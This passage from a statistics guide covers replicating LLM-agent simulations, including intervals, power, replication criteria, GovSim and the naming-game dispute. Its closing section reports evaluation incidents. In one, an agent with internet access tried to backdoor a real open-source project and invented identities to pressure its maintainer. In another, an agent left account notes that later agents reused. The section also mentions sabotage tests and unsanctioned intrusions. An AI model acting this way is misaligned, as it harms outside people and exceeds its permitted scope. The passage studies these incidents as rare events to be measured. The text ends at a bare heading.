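[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95%.

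In the baseline version of the naming game, 7 of 20 runs settled on M, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 18% to 57%. Here *p* = 0.35 and *z*²/*n* = 0.192, so the centre of the interval is (0.35 + 0.096) / 1.192 = 0.374 and its half-width is 1.96 × √(0.0114 + 0.0024) / 1.192 = 0.193. For 20 of 20 runs, the interval is 84% to 100%.

The Bayesian version starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate before seeing the data. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the distribution after *k* successes in *n* runs is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the interval is 84% to 99.9%.

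Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about large samples less than the title of the second paper suggests. Miller requires many observations and suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works with thousands of observations, but they see no reason to keep it, because nobody can say exactly how many are enough and the alternatives are as easy to use. With a few dozen runs, Bowyer and colleagues' advice is clearly better.

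Their evidence for Bayesian intervals in particular is weaker than it looks. In the main experiments, they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. The Wilson interval performed well in the main test and needs no prior, so it is the simpler default for the share of runs with some outcome.

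### Intervals for other measures

For a measure such as average payoff or stance assortativity, a replicator can use a bootstrap over runs:

1. Calculate the measure for each run.
2. Draw the same number of runs at random from those results, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the drawn values, and repeat the draw 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the 95% interval.

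To compare two conditions, the replicator repeatedly draws runs from each condition separately and records the difference each time. Even if the measure has to be calculated from all the data at once, the replicator must still draw whole runs, because drawing individual agents or messages would reintroduce pseudoreplication.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the design or the measure is complicated, while Bowyer and colleagues found that it gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. With three runs, for example, 1 in 27 bootstrap resamples (3.7%) consists entirely of the lowest run, and the same share consists entirely of the highest. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval always stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If results are symmetric around the true average, all three runs fall on the same side of it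 a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

An interval based on the *t* distribution makes some allowance for small samples. It is the average plus or minus *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *n* is the number of runs. For a 95% interval, *t* is 4.30 with three runs, 2.26 with ten and 2.05 with thirty. This method assumes that run averages are roughly normal, which cannot be confirmed from a handful of runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which criticises earlier work for relying on single runs, used it for a simulated technology forum. The study compared 30 runs, each with a different seed and lasting 30 simulated days, with 30 separate 30-day periods from Voat, a real discussion site.

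### How many runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level. To compare two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

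In the naming game, 35% of baseline runs settled on M, compared with 55% when the scaffold paired every agent once per round. The mean of these rates, *p̄*, is 0.45. The first part of the bracket is 1.96 × √0.495 = 1.379 and the second is 0.84 × √0.475 = 0.579. The square of their sum is 3.83, and dividing this by 0.2² gives about 96 runs per condition.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
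|---|---|
| 35% and 45% | 376 |
| 35% and 55% | 96 |
| 35% and 65% | 43 |
| 35% and 75% | 24 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Downes and colleagues made 20 runs per version, which gave them only about a 24% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 35% and 55%. With one rate at 35%, the other would have to be about 78% or higher for 20 runs per version to give an 80% chance of detection. The six non-significant comparisons therefore do not rule out moderate differences. Showing that the rates are equivalent would require an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as negligible.

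For an average, the corresponding formula is *n* = 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)², where *s* is the standard deviation across runs and *d* is the difference to detect. Ye and colleagues reported in their position paper that stance assortativity rose by 0.030 when the feed doubled. Their p-value implies that *s* was about 0.046, so detecting a rise of that size would take about 37 runs per condition, slightly more than the 30 they ran.

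A replicator who plans around a published effect will often do too few runs, because small studies tend to reach significance only when chance has inflated the effect. A safer choice for *d* is the smallest difference that would matter to the claim being tested.

Pairing can reduce the number. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other and the shared difficulty cancels out. If each model's scores have variance *v* and the correlation between them is *r*, the variance of the difference is 2*v*(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third and arrives at 969 questions. With the stated inputs, the formula gives 727.)

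In a simulation study, a replicator can pair runs by giving both conditions the same network and order of speakers. Pairing helps more the longer the paired runs stay alike. If chance events soon make them diverge, the correlation between their outcomes, *r*, will be close to zero and pairing will barely reduce the number of runs needed, although it will do no harm.

### The smallest p-value a few runs can give

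With very few runs, a study may be unable to reach significance whatever it finds. A permutation test, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, is a clear example. It reshuffles results between the two conditions, as the endpoint test by Gao and colleagues does, but with so few runs it can use every possible assignment instead of a random selection.

With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six results belong to the first condition. The strongest possible outcome is that every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other. Only the observed assignment and its reverse are that extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With *r* runs per condition, the smallest p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose *r* runs from 2*r*.

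| Runs per condition | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Zheng and colleagues reached this limit when they removed part of the agents' memory system and compared three runs with three. The p-value was 0.10 in both scenarios, and they called the result exploratory. Their main comparison had eight runs against five, which allows 1,287 assignments. In one scenario the two groups' results did not overlap, and the p-value was 1/1,287, or 0.0008. They also tested five other models, with three runs per condition in each scenario. No single comparison of three runs with three could be significant, but the average effect was positive for all five models. The probability of that by chance is 1/2⁵, or 0.031. The two-sided probability, which also counts the case where all five effects are negative,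 is 0.063.

Making several comparisons increases the number of runs needed. A study that tests six variants against a baseline with the Holm correction needs at least one p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, to find any significant difference. In a two-sided permutation test, four runs per condition can't produce a p-value that small. Five can, but only if every result in one condition is higher than every result in the other. With three runs per condition, a *t*-test may return a p-value much smaller than 0.10, the permutation test's minimum, but it assumes normally distributed results, and six results are too few to check that assumption.

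### Runs grouped by scenario, prompt or day

Reducing each run to one number removes the dependence between its agents, but runs can still fall into groups, for instance when a study makes five runs in each of eight scenarios. For grouped data, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlations within each group. In one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

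Clustered standard errors need many groups to be reliable. In artificial data with few observations, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were still too small, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage. Qiu found a similar weakness in a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, whose nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. To correct this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores, but it requires earlier data with enough groups.

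Hierarchical models estimate the variation within and between groups together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayesian models of this type for AI evaluations with nested data and expensive tests. The main feature of these models is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has few observations. Suppose agents cooperate in 60% of runs overall, but in all five runs of one scenario. If the hierarchical model gives the overall rate the weight of ten runs, based on how much the scenarios vary, its estimate for that scenario is (0.6 × 10 + 5) / 15, or 73%. Using only that scenario's runs would give 100%, and ignoring differences between scenarios would give 60%.

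NIST, the US standards agency, compared models that include random group effects with simpler methods that avoid regression. When the models fitted the data well, they gave accuracy estimates similar to those from the simpler methods and needed less data to estimate the uncertainty. The models also depend on more assumptions, though the analyst can check some of them. With only two or three scenarios, the data provide very little information about how scenarios differ, so the prior largely determines the estimate of that difference.

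*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still uses frequentist methods, which define error rates over imagined repetitions of a study, although one of the intervals it recommends supports the case for Bayesian ones. It treats the choice of method as less important than reporting uncertainty at all. The choice makes little difference for a simulation study with one prompt and one scenario, as the two intervals for 20 of 20 runs show. It matters more with many small groups, where a hierarchical model can use information from all the groups to estimate each one, unlike separate intervals.

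### Pilots and stopping rules for expensive runs

A run with many agents over many simulated days can cost too much to repeat 96 times. A pilot of a few runs helps to set a budget and often exposes faults in the scaffold, but it gives only a rough idea of the variation. If results are roughly normal, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate from five runs, at 95% confidence. The required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it could be more than eight times the number calculated from the pilot. Planning for a standard deviation somewhat above the pilot's estimate is therefore sensible.

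A pilot study divides up the variance more accurately when it covers many scenarios. Zhou and colleagues estimated the intraclass correlation with an average error of about 0.1 using two or three attempts at each of about 50 problems. Qiu recommends at least 15 groups. With six groups, errors in the predicted increase in the standard deviation ranged from −38% to +20%.

Sequential designs save runs by checking the results as they arrive, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect when there is none. Pocock's correction, a standard remedy, requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each of the five tests. The researcher has to fix the number of tests before the first run.

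A study can also stop when its estimate is precise enough. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends sampling until a Bayesian interval reaches a width chosen in advance. With a Wilson interval and a target width of 20 percentage points, a study needs 93 runs if half of them end in M but only 16 if all of them do. But if the true rate were 95%, the first 16 runs would all end in M 44% of the time, and the study would stop with an estimate of 100%. The interval, from 81% to 100%, would still include the true rate, so the report should lead with the interval.

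*Don't Pass@k* also recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. For two equally precise 95% intervals, this means requiring a p-value below about 0.006 rather than 0.05, so a study that follows this rule needs more runs than the table above gives.

Stopping rules can also work separately for each scenario. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a design that stops repeating a test item once its results are consistent, and ends the whole evaluation once the overall interval is narrow enough. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the results so far to choose which prompt to sample next, and needed fewer samples than sampling all prompts equally. In a simulation study, this method would assign more runs to the scenarios with the least certain outcomes. The overall average then has to give each scenario its planned weight,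 since a simple average of all runs would give too much weight to the uncertain scenarios. The rules should also decide only whether to start another run, because ending a run as soon as something striking happens would change the outcome being measured.

### More runs or more scenarios

The best division of a budget depends on what a new scenario costs compared with another run. If preparing a scenario costs *c*_s and a run costs *c*_r, the formula from Zhou and colleagues gives the most precise number of runs per scenario as

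*R* = √[(σ_w² / σ_b²) × (*c*_s / *c*_r)],

where σ_b is now the standard deviation between scenarios. Take 15 percentage points between scenarios and 20 between runs, as before, and suppose a scenario costs as much to prepare as ten runs. Then *R* = √(1.78 × 10), or about 4. The table compares three ways to spend a budget worth about 140 runs.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
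|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 5.7 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 6.9 |

The 40 runs across ten scenarios give a more precise overall average than 100 runs across four. If adding scenarios took no extra work, running each one once would give the most precise average. Zhou and colleagues still advise two or three runs of each, because with only one, a replicator cannot separate the variation between scenarios from the variation between runs. These calculations apply to claims about scenarios in general. A replicator who wants to know whether one published scenario gives the published result should use every run on that scenario.

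When the budget allows only two or three runs in total, the most useful report lists each run's result and describes the range, without a p-value. It should also give the seeds, dates and complete logs, so that another team can add runs to the set while the model is still available.

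## Judging whether the replication succeeded

Researchers use several criteria to decide whether a replication reproduced the original result, and the same data can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose a study reports that five agents sharing a lake kept its fish stock alive for a simulated year in 14 of 20 runs, and concludes that such groups usually succeed. In a replication with the same model and prompt, the stock survives in 9 of 20 runs.

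### One result under six criteria

Many replicators check whether the new result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the old one. If "usually" means more than half the time, the replication fails by this criterion, because its 45% is below half while the original 70% is above. But the original was not significantly above 50% either (p = 0.12). The criterion also doesn't account for the size of the difference between the two results. With 300 runs in each study, 70% and 58% would both be significantly above 50%, so the replication would pass despite a fall of 12 percentage points.

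A replicator could instead test the two results against each other. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.20 for 14 of 20 against 9 of 20, so the 25-point gap is not significant. The underlying rates could still differ substantially, because combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of −5 to 50 points for the difference. If a non-significant difference counted as a successful replication, making fewer runs would make success more likely.

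The next option is to check whether the original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% interval. That interval runs from 26% to 66%, so the replication fails by this criterion because the original estimate was 70%. The criterion treats the original estimate as exact, although it came from only 20 runs. If two studies of equal size measure the same true rate, the original estimate falls outside the replication's interval about 17% of the time. This happens more often when the replication is larger. If the true rate is 70% and the replication has 2,000 runs, an original estimate from 20 runs falls outside the interval about 85% of the time.

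A prediction interval allows for chance in both studies. It gives the range in which a new batch of *m* runs should fall if it has the same underlying rate as the original *n* runs:

*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*)).

With *p* = 0.7 and 20 runs in each study, the interval is roughly 42% to 98%. The replication's result of 45% is just inside, so the replication passes. This test is weak when the original study is small, because almost any result is then compatible with the original, including one that contradicts its conclusion.

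Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The replicator chooses an equivalence margin, here 10 points, and claims that the results match only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The method makes two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10. In the example, the interval is about −1 to 46 points, so the replicator can't claim either equivalence or a difference of more than 10 points.

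Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask for margins set in advance, for instance two standard deviations around the reported mean, with comparable bands for the spread of results, disagreement on individual items and later statistical estimates. In text labelling, the standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies between passes. In the lake example, each run either succeeds or fails, so the standard deviation between runs is √(0.7 × 0.3), or 46 percentage points, and a band of two standard deviations around 70% covers every result from 0% to 100%. If the replicator instead uses the standard deviation of a 20-run average, the band is about 50% to 90%, and a result of 45% fails. The replicator therefore has to specify in the registered criterion which standard deviation applies.

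| Criterion | Calculation | Result for 9 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction and significant | 45% is below half | Fails |
| No significant difference | p = 0.20 | Passes |
| Original estimate inside the replication's interval | 70% against 26–66% | Fails |
| Replication inside the prediction interval | 45% against 42–98% | Passes |
| Difference inside a 10-point margin | 90% interval of −1 to 46 points | Not shown |
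| Within two standard deviations | 0–100% or 50–90% | Passes or fails |

### How many runs it takes to show that two results match

If the true rates are equal, the number of runs each study needs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is approximately

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 1.28)² / δ²,

where δ is the margin. Near a rate of 50% and with a margin of 10 points, this is 0.5 × 8.56 / 0.01, or roughly 430 runs on each side. A margin of 20 points needs about 107. If the true rates differ by 5 points, which is still inside the 10-point margin, the requirement rises to about 1,240. With 20 runs each, even two identical results of 10 out of 20 would leave an interval of about ±26 points.

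The replicator can enlarge only the new sample, not the original. If the original study has 20 runs and a rate of 70%, the 90% confidence interval for that rate extends about 17 points in each direction, so no replication, however large, can show equivalence within 10 points.

Testing a study's general claim is often more practical than testing its exact rate. For example, the claim that groups usually succeed means that the success rate is above 50%. If the true rate is 70%, about 47 new runs give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 50%. The equivalence test is suitable when the claim is about the exact rate, or when a later study will use that rate as a baseline.

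### Registering the criterion beforehand

Someone who has already seen the result of 9 of 20 can choose a criterion that gives the verdict they prefer. A critic will cite the replication's interval, and the original team will cite the prediction interval. Preregistering the criterion in a dated public record before the first run prevents this.

Simulations make selective reporting especially easy because another batch may take only an afternoon. If the true success rate is 30% and the replicator counts 9 or more successes in 20 runs as a pass, a single batch passes 11% of the time. If the replicator runs three batches and reports the best, the chance of reporting a pass rises to 30%. Trying several prompts and reporting the best one also raises this chance. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that nobody expects researchers to report every prompt they tried and that researchers are not used to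 doing so, which allows honest error as well as selection.

For the lake example, the replicator could register a plan to make 50 runs and calculate a 95% Wilson interval for the share that survive the year. If the whole interval is above 50%, which takes at least 32 successes, the claim has replicated. If the whole interval is below 50%, which takes 18 successes or fewer, it has not. A result of 19 to 31 successes is uninformative. The replicator would repeat runs that stop because the provider's service fails, but keep runs with unreadable replies. The registration should also give the reason for any margin, since 10 points may matter much more for one claim than for another.

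### The GovSim study

The lake example is a simplified version of GovSim, a simulation that at least three other teams have tried to reproduce. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim to test whether language-model agents can manage a shared resource. Five agents, all using the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch. A moderator then announces every agent's catch, and the agents discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

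When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons between them, or 10 each, without reducing next month's stock. An agent that does this for a year catches 120 tons. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues report results for 16 models (their text counts 15), with five runs per scenario at a temperature of zero. In the fishery, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived the full year in all five runs, Claude 3 Opus in three, Qwen-110B in two and GPT-4 in one. The other eleven models never did. GPT-4o did best across the three scenarios, surviving in 8 of 15 runs (53%). Piatti and colleagues concluded that all but the most powerful models fail to sustain the resource.

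They suspected that the weaker models could not foresee what would happen if every agent took a large catch. As a possible remedy, they tested universalization, the principle from moral philosophy of asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Survival rose by four months on average across models and scenarios (p < 0.001). In the fishery, survival with Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral rose from one month to the full twelve in every run.

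### What the reproductions found

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with eight of the original models and three runs per model, with and without the added sentence. It used the original code after repairing outdated dependencies and setup files. The table shows the average number of months survived. The row labelled GPT-4 in the original results with the added sentence is probably GPT-4-turbo, because its published improvements are consistent with GPT-4-turbo's baseline in all three scenarios.

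| Model | Original | Reproduction | Original, with sentence | Reproduction, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 (labelled GPT-4) | 12.0 |
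| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Without the sentence, the same two models survived the year in both studies and the same six failed. A randomly chosen pair would have matched the original two survivors only once in 28 times. This is better evidence than three runs of any single model, because 3 successes out of 3 leave a 95% interval of 44% to 100% for the success rate. Curvo and colleagues considered three runs enough to check agreement within the original error margin, but accepted that others might see this as a limitation. Cost limits the number of runs. Piatti and colleagues estimated $11 for a full run with GPT-4-turbo, so 430 runs would have cost about $4,700.

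The two-standard-deviation band works badly on these data. All five original runs with Llama-3-8B ended after one month, so the standard deviation is zero and the band has no width. The reproduction's result of two months therefore counts as a failure, although both results are early collapses. For GPT-3.5 with the added sentence, the original result was 8.0 months with a standard deviation of 4.9. The band then covers the whole possible range of 1 to 12 months, so the reproduction could not have failed.

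Some of the other measures differ too much for chance to be a likely cause. The original study put over-usage, the share of catches above the sustainable limit, at 35% for Llama-2-13B, while the reproduction by Curvo and colleagues put it at 100%. The reproduction also reports that Llama-2-7B agents caught an average of 30 tons each in runs that lasted one month, although five agents sharing a lake of 100 tons can't average more than 20. The two teams probably calculated at least one measure differently. Applying the same formula to both sets of logs would show whether they did.

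Two other teams worked on the same study. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (2025), van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues report that they reproduced the original results "to a large degree", including the advantage of larger models. They also found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026) tested recent small open models and challenges the claim that only the largest models succeed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has about 14 billion weights, reached a sustainable equilibrium. Curvo and colleagues had reported support for the claim, but the two findings are compatible because rerunning the old models reproduces the old pattern, while the newer small model shows that the pattern is not a general rule.

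A change of story also weakened the link between model size and success. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to remove at a loss to themselves, and kept the mathematics equivalent. Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, which had all failed in the fishery, now survived the year in every run. Curvo and colleagues suggest that loss aversion, a tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, explains this. They also noticed agents proposing a rota, as people often do with chores, which the models may have learned from their training text. Either way, a collapse in the fishery does not show that a model is generally unable to manage a shared resource.

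### What made universalization work

All three teams tested prompts based on universalization. Curvo and colleagues found that adding the universalization sentence lengthened survival by 10 months for Llama-3-8B, 11 for GPT-3.5 and about 6 for Mistral-7B. Silverio and colleagues also confirmed the benefit, but attributed it mainly to the prompt's numerical instructions rather than its moral principle. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

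The original wording makes this plausible. In the fishery, the sentence reads "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", with a number in place of F. It contains no moral term, and it gives the agent the sustainable catch, which many models had found hard to calculate. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues asked the models to calculate the limit themselves. Accuracy on that test explained 76% to 82% of the variation in how long the models survived in the simulation, depending on the version of the question.

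GPT-4o's results support the same conclusion. Without the sentence, its agents survived the year but fished cautiously, catching an average of only 71 tons each. With the sentence, they caught 117 of a possible 120. The reproduction found almost the same rise, from 71 to 116. An agent that knows the limit can fish right up to it, whereas a moral appeal to restraint would not obviously make agents catch more fish.

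Piatti and colleagues proposed that the sentence made the long-term consequences of everyone's actions more salient, not that it made the agents more virtuous. A number does that very directly. The finding by Silverio and colleagues fits the diagnosis that weaker models fail to work out those consequences. But it weakens the case for crediting universalization as a way of reasoning, because a number could help an agent that never considers what everybody else should do.

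The original comparison could not separate the two explanations, because the agents received either the whole sentence or nothing. A test needs four conditions:

| | No number | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No universalization | Original rules only | "The lake can replace up to 50 tons a month" |
| Universalization | "Consider what would happen if everyone fished as you do" | Both sentences |

If the number alone works as well as both sentences, and the appeal alone does little, the benefit comes from the number. This may depend on the model. van Erven and colleagues found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones handled implied limits better. A result from 2024 models is therefore not enough to judge how useful the abstract appeal is today.

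A fourth reproduction of the original comparison would only have confirmed again that the sentence helps. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns against confusing generative sufficiency with mechanistic plausibility. A simulation is generatively sufficient if it can produce the pattern of interest. Its mechanism is plausible if there is reason to think the pattern arises the way the researchers propose. Replication provides evidence of sufficiency, but support for the mechanism has to come from conditions in which rival explanations predict different results.

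### The dispute over the naming game

The same problem is behind a disagreement over the naming game, in which Ashery and colleagues found that groups of language-model agents settle on a shared name. Barrie and Tornberg point out that in the classic model, two agents that choose the same word delete all the others from their lists. This rule makes later matches more likely, which explains why a convention forms. Language-model agents have no such rule. They reply to a prompt, and whatever they learned from their training text could affect the reply.

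Barrie and Tornberg argue that a model can recognise a coordination game and reproduce the known outcome because its training data include descriptions of such games and how they end. They call the behaviour observationally equivalent to data leakage, meaning that agents that developed a convention would produce the same results as agents that recalled one.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues argue that an agent relying on recall would ignore the course of the game and converge on a predetermined symbol. They add that a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, without importing assumptions from its training. In cooperation games, models often behave differently from both humans and a player who "knows the trick". Finally, they argue that the strength and direction of the collective preference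 vary from model to model, which suggests that the preference arises from the interaction.

These replies count against a strong version of the leakage claim, in which the model has memorised the winning name. They count less against a weaker version, in which the model has learned only that players in such games end up agreeing. An agent with that knowledge could use the history in the prompt to decide which name to follow, so the group could agree on any name. Differences between models don't settle the matter either, since the models have different training data.

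More runs of the standard game won't decide between the two accounts. A better test would change the rules so that converging on one name is the wrong outcome, for instance by paying agents when their names differ and fining them when they match. Agents that respond to the stated payoffs should then stop converging, while agents that repeat a remembered outcome should continue. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying how a model's perception of the game changes during play.

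### Re-runs under stricter conditions

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) extends this criticism to the wider literature. It sets six requirements for a simulation of collective behaviour, whose initials form the name:

- **Profile:** agents should differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** they should really interact.
- **Memory:** they should keep a record of what happened.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt should not dictate the outcome.
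- **Unawareness:** agents should not be able to guess the hypothesis.
- **Realism:** researchers should compare the result with real data rather than only with a simplified theory.

The paper re-ran five published studies in a framework that enforces these requirements, and the reported phenomena often failed to appear. It argues that many published effects come from the experimental design. For example, if the prompt reveals which effect the experiment is about, an agent may produce that effect because it has learned what usually happens in such experiments.

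The original teams could answer that these re-runs do not test whether their results recur. A re-run that changes the personas, memory and instructions together is a robustness check, which can fail even if the original result is perfectly repeatable. Such a failure also does not show which change removed the effect. Some requirements may not suit every claim. For example, identical agents are a flaw in a model of a human town but the right choice for studying how copies of one product behave together.

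That defence works better for the published numbers than for their interpretation. If an effect disappears when agents can no longer guess the hypothesis, a claim about social behaviour in general is doubtful, even if an exact re-run would reproduce every figure. To identify the cause, a replicator would first repeat the original design and then introduce the requirements one at a time.

### Verdicts

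A verdict should name the claim it applies to, because one study can contain claims that fare differently.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o sustain the fishery, while six weaker models fail | The same models survived and failed in the reproduction by Curvo and colleagues | Replicated |
| Groups survive in about 70% of runs (example) | 14 of 20 runs, then 4 of 20: a fall of at least 19 points at 95% confidence | Not replicated |
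| Groups survive in about 70% of runs (example) | 14 of 20 runs, then 9 of 20: a difference of −5 to 50 points | Uninformative |
| Universalization makes agents manage the resource better | The added sentence helps again, but mainly because of its number | Replicated with another explanation |

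## Testing a single rare event

Reports of simulation studies sometimes centre on one striking event, such as an agent lying to its partners or voting for its own removal. A replicator then has no published rate to compare with their own, and has to find out how often the event happens before investigating what caused it.

### What one occurrence establishes

An event that occurred once is possible under the condition in which it occurred. One occurrence therefore refutes a claim that agents never behave that way, but it gives almost no information about how often they do.

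The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians usually call the exact interval, shows how little a single run reveals about an event's rate. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed number of events, or more, would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed number, or fewer, would occur 2.5% of the time. If the event occurred in a study's only run, the lower limit is 2.5%, because an event with that rate occurs in a single run 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 100%, because even an event that always occurs would fit the result.

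The Wilson interval is too narrow for a single rare event, though it is a good default for common outcomes. If the event occurs once in one run, the interval is 21% to 100%. An event with a true rate of 10% has a one in ten chance of occurring in the first run, and the Wilson interval would then exclude the true rate. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary.

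### Checking the log and defining the event

The replicator should read the raw log first, because an error in the parser or in the program that classifies transcripts may have produced the apparent event. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would sabotage research without being prompted to. Its plot showed some sabotage rates above zero, but AISI reviewed those cases by hand and attributed them to mistakes by the language model that judged the transcripts.

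False alarms are an especially large problem when the event is rare. Suppose 1% of runs contain the event, and an automatic judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. About two-thirds of the flagged runs are then false alarms.

The next step is to define the event with a rule that another person could apply. In a simulated fishery, "the agent deceived the others" is too vague, but a usable rule might be "the agent promised a maximum catch in the group discussion and exceeded it the following month". The rule should describe the behaviour without the accidental details of the first case, since an event defined as "Agent 3 broke its promise in month 4" would hardly ever recur. Two people can then apply the rule to the same transcripts, without knowing which condition each transcript came from, and compare their decisions.

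### Counting events and counting runs

In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. The agents had internet access and were supposed to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

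| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The figures for the other five models follow by subtraction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine runs for Mythos 5.

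According to AISI, the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they are not independent observations. For example, an agent that invents an identity, opens an account under it and posts from the account has taken several actions as part of one plan. The number of runs with at least one action is therefore a better count than the number of actions.

The ten runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI does not present the 17 and 2 actions as a comparison between models, and that AISI's report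 does not establish that the test conditions matched. AISI concludes that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, but says it cannot yet judge how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

Calculating an event's rate requires counting the runs in which it could have occurred, which can be difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search, separate from AISI's, for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

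Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a meaningless rate, because an agent without internet access cannot break into an outside system, and a first scan for signs of access flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for closer review.

In small simulations, too, the rate of a rare event should be calculated only from runs in which the event was possible. An agent cannot break a promise in a run without a discussion phase, and it cannot choose an unlikely action if the top-p setting removes that action from the draw.

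### Two hundred possible surprises

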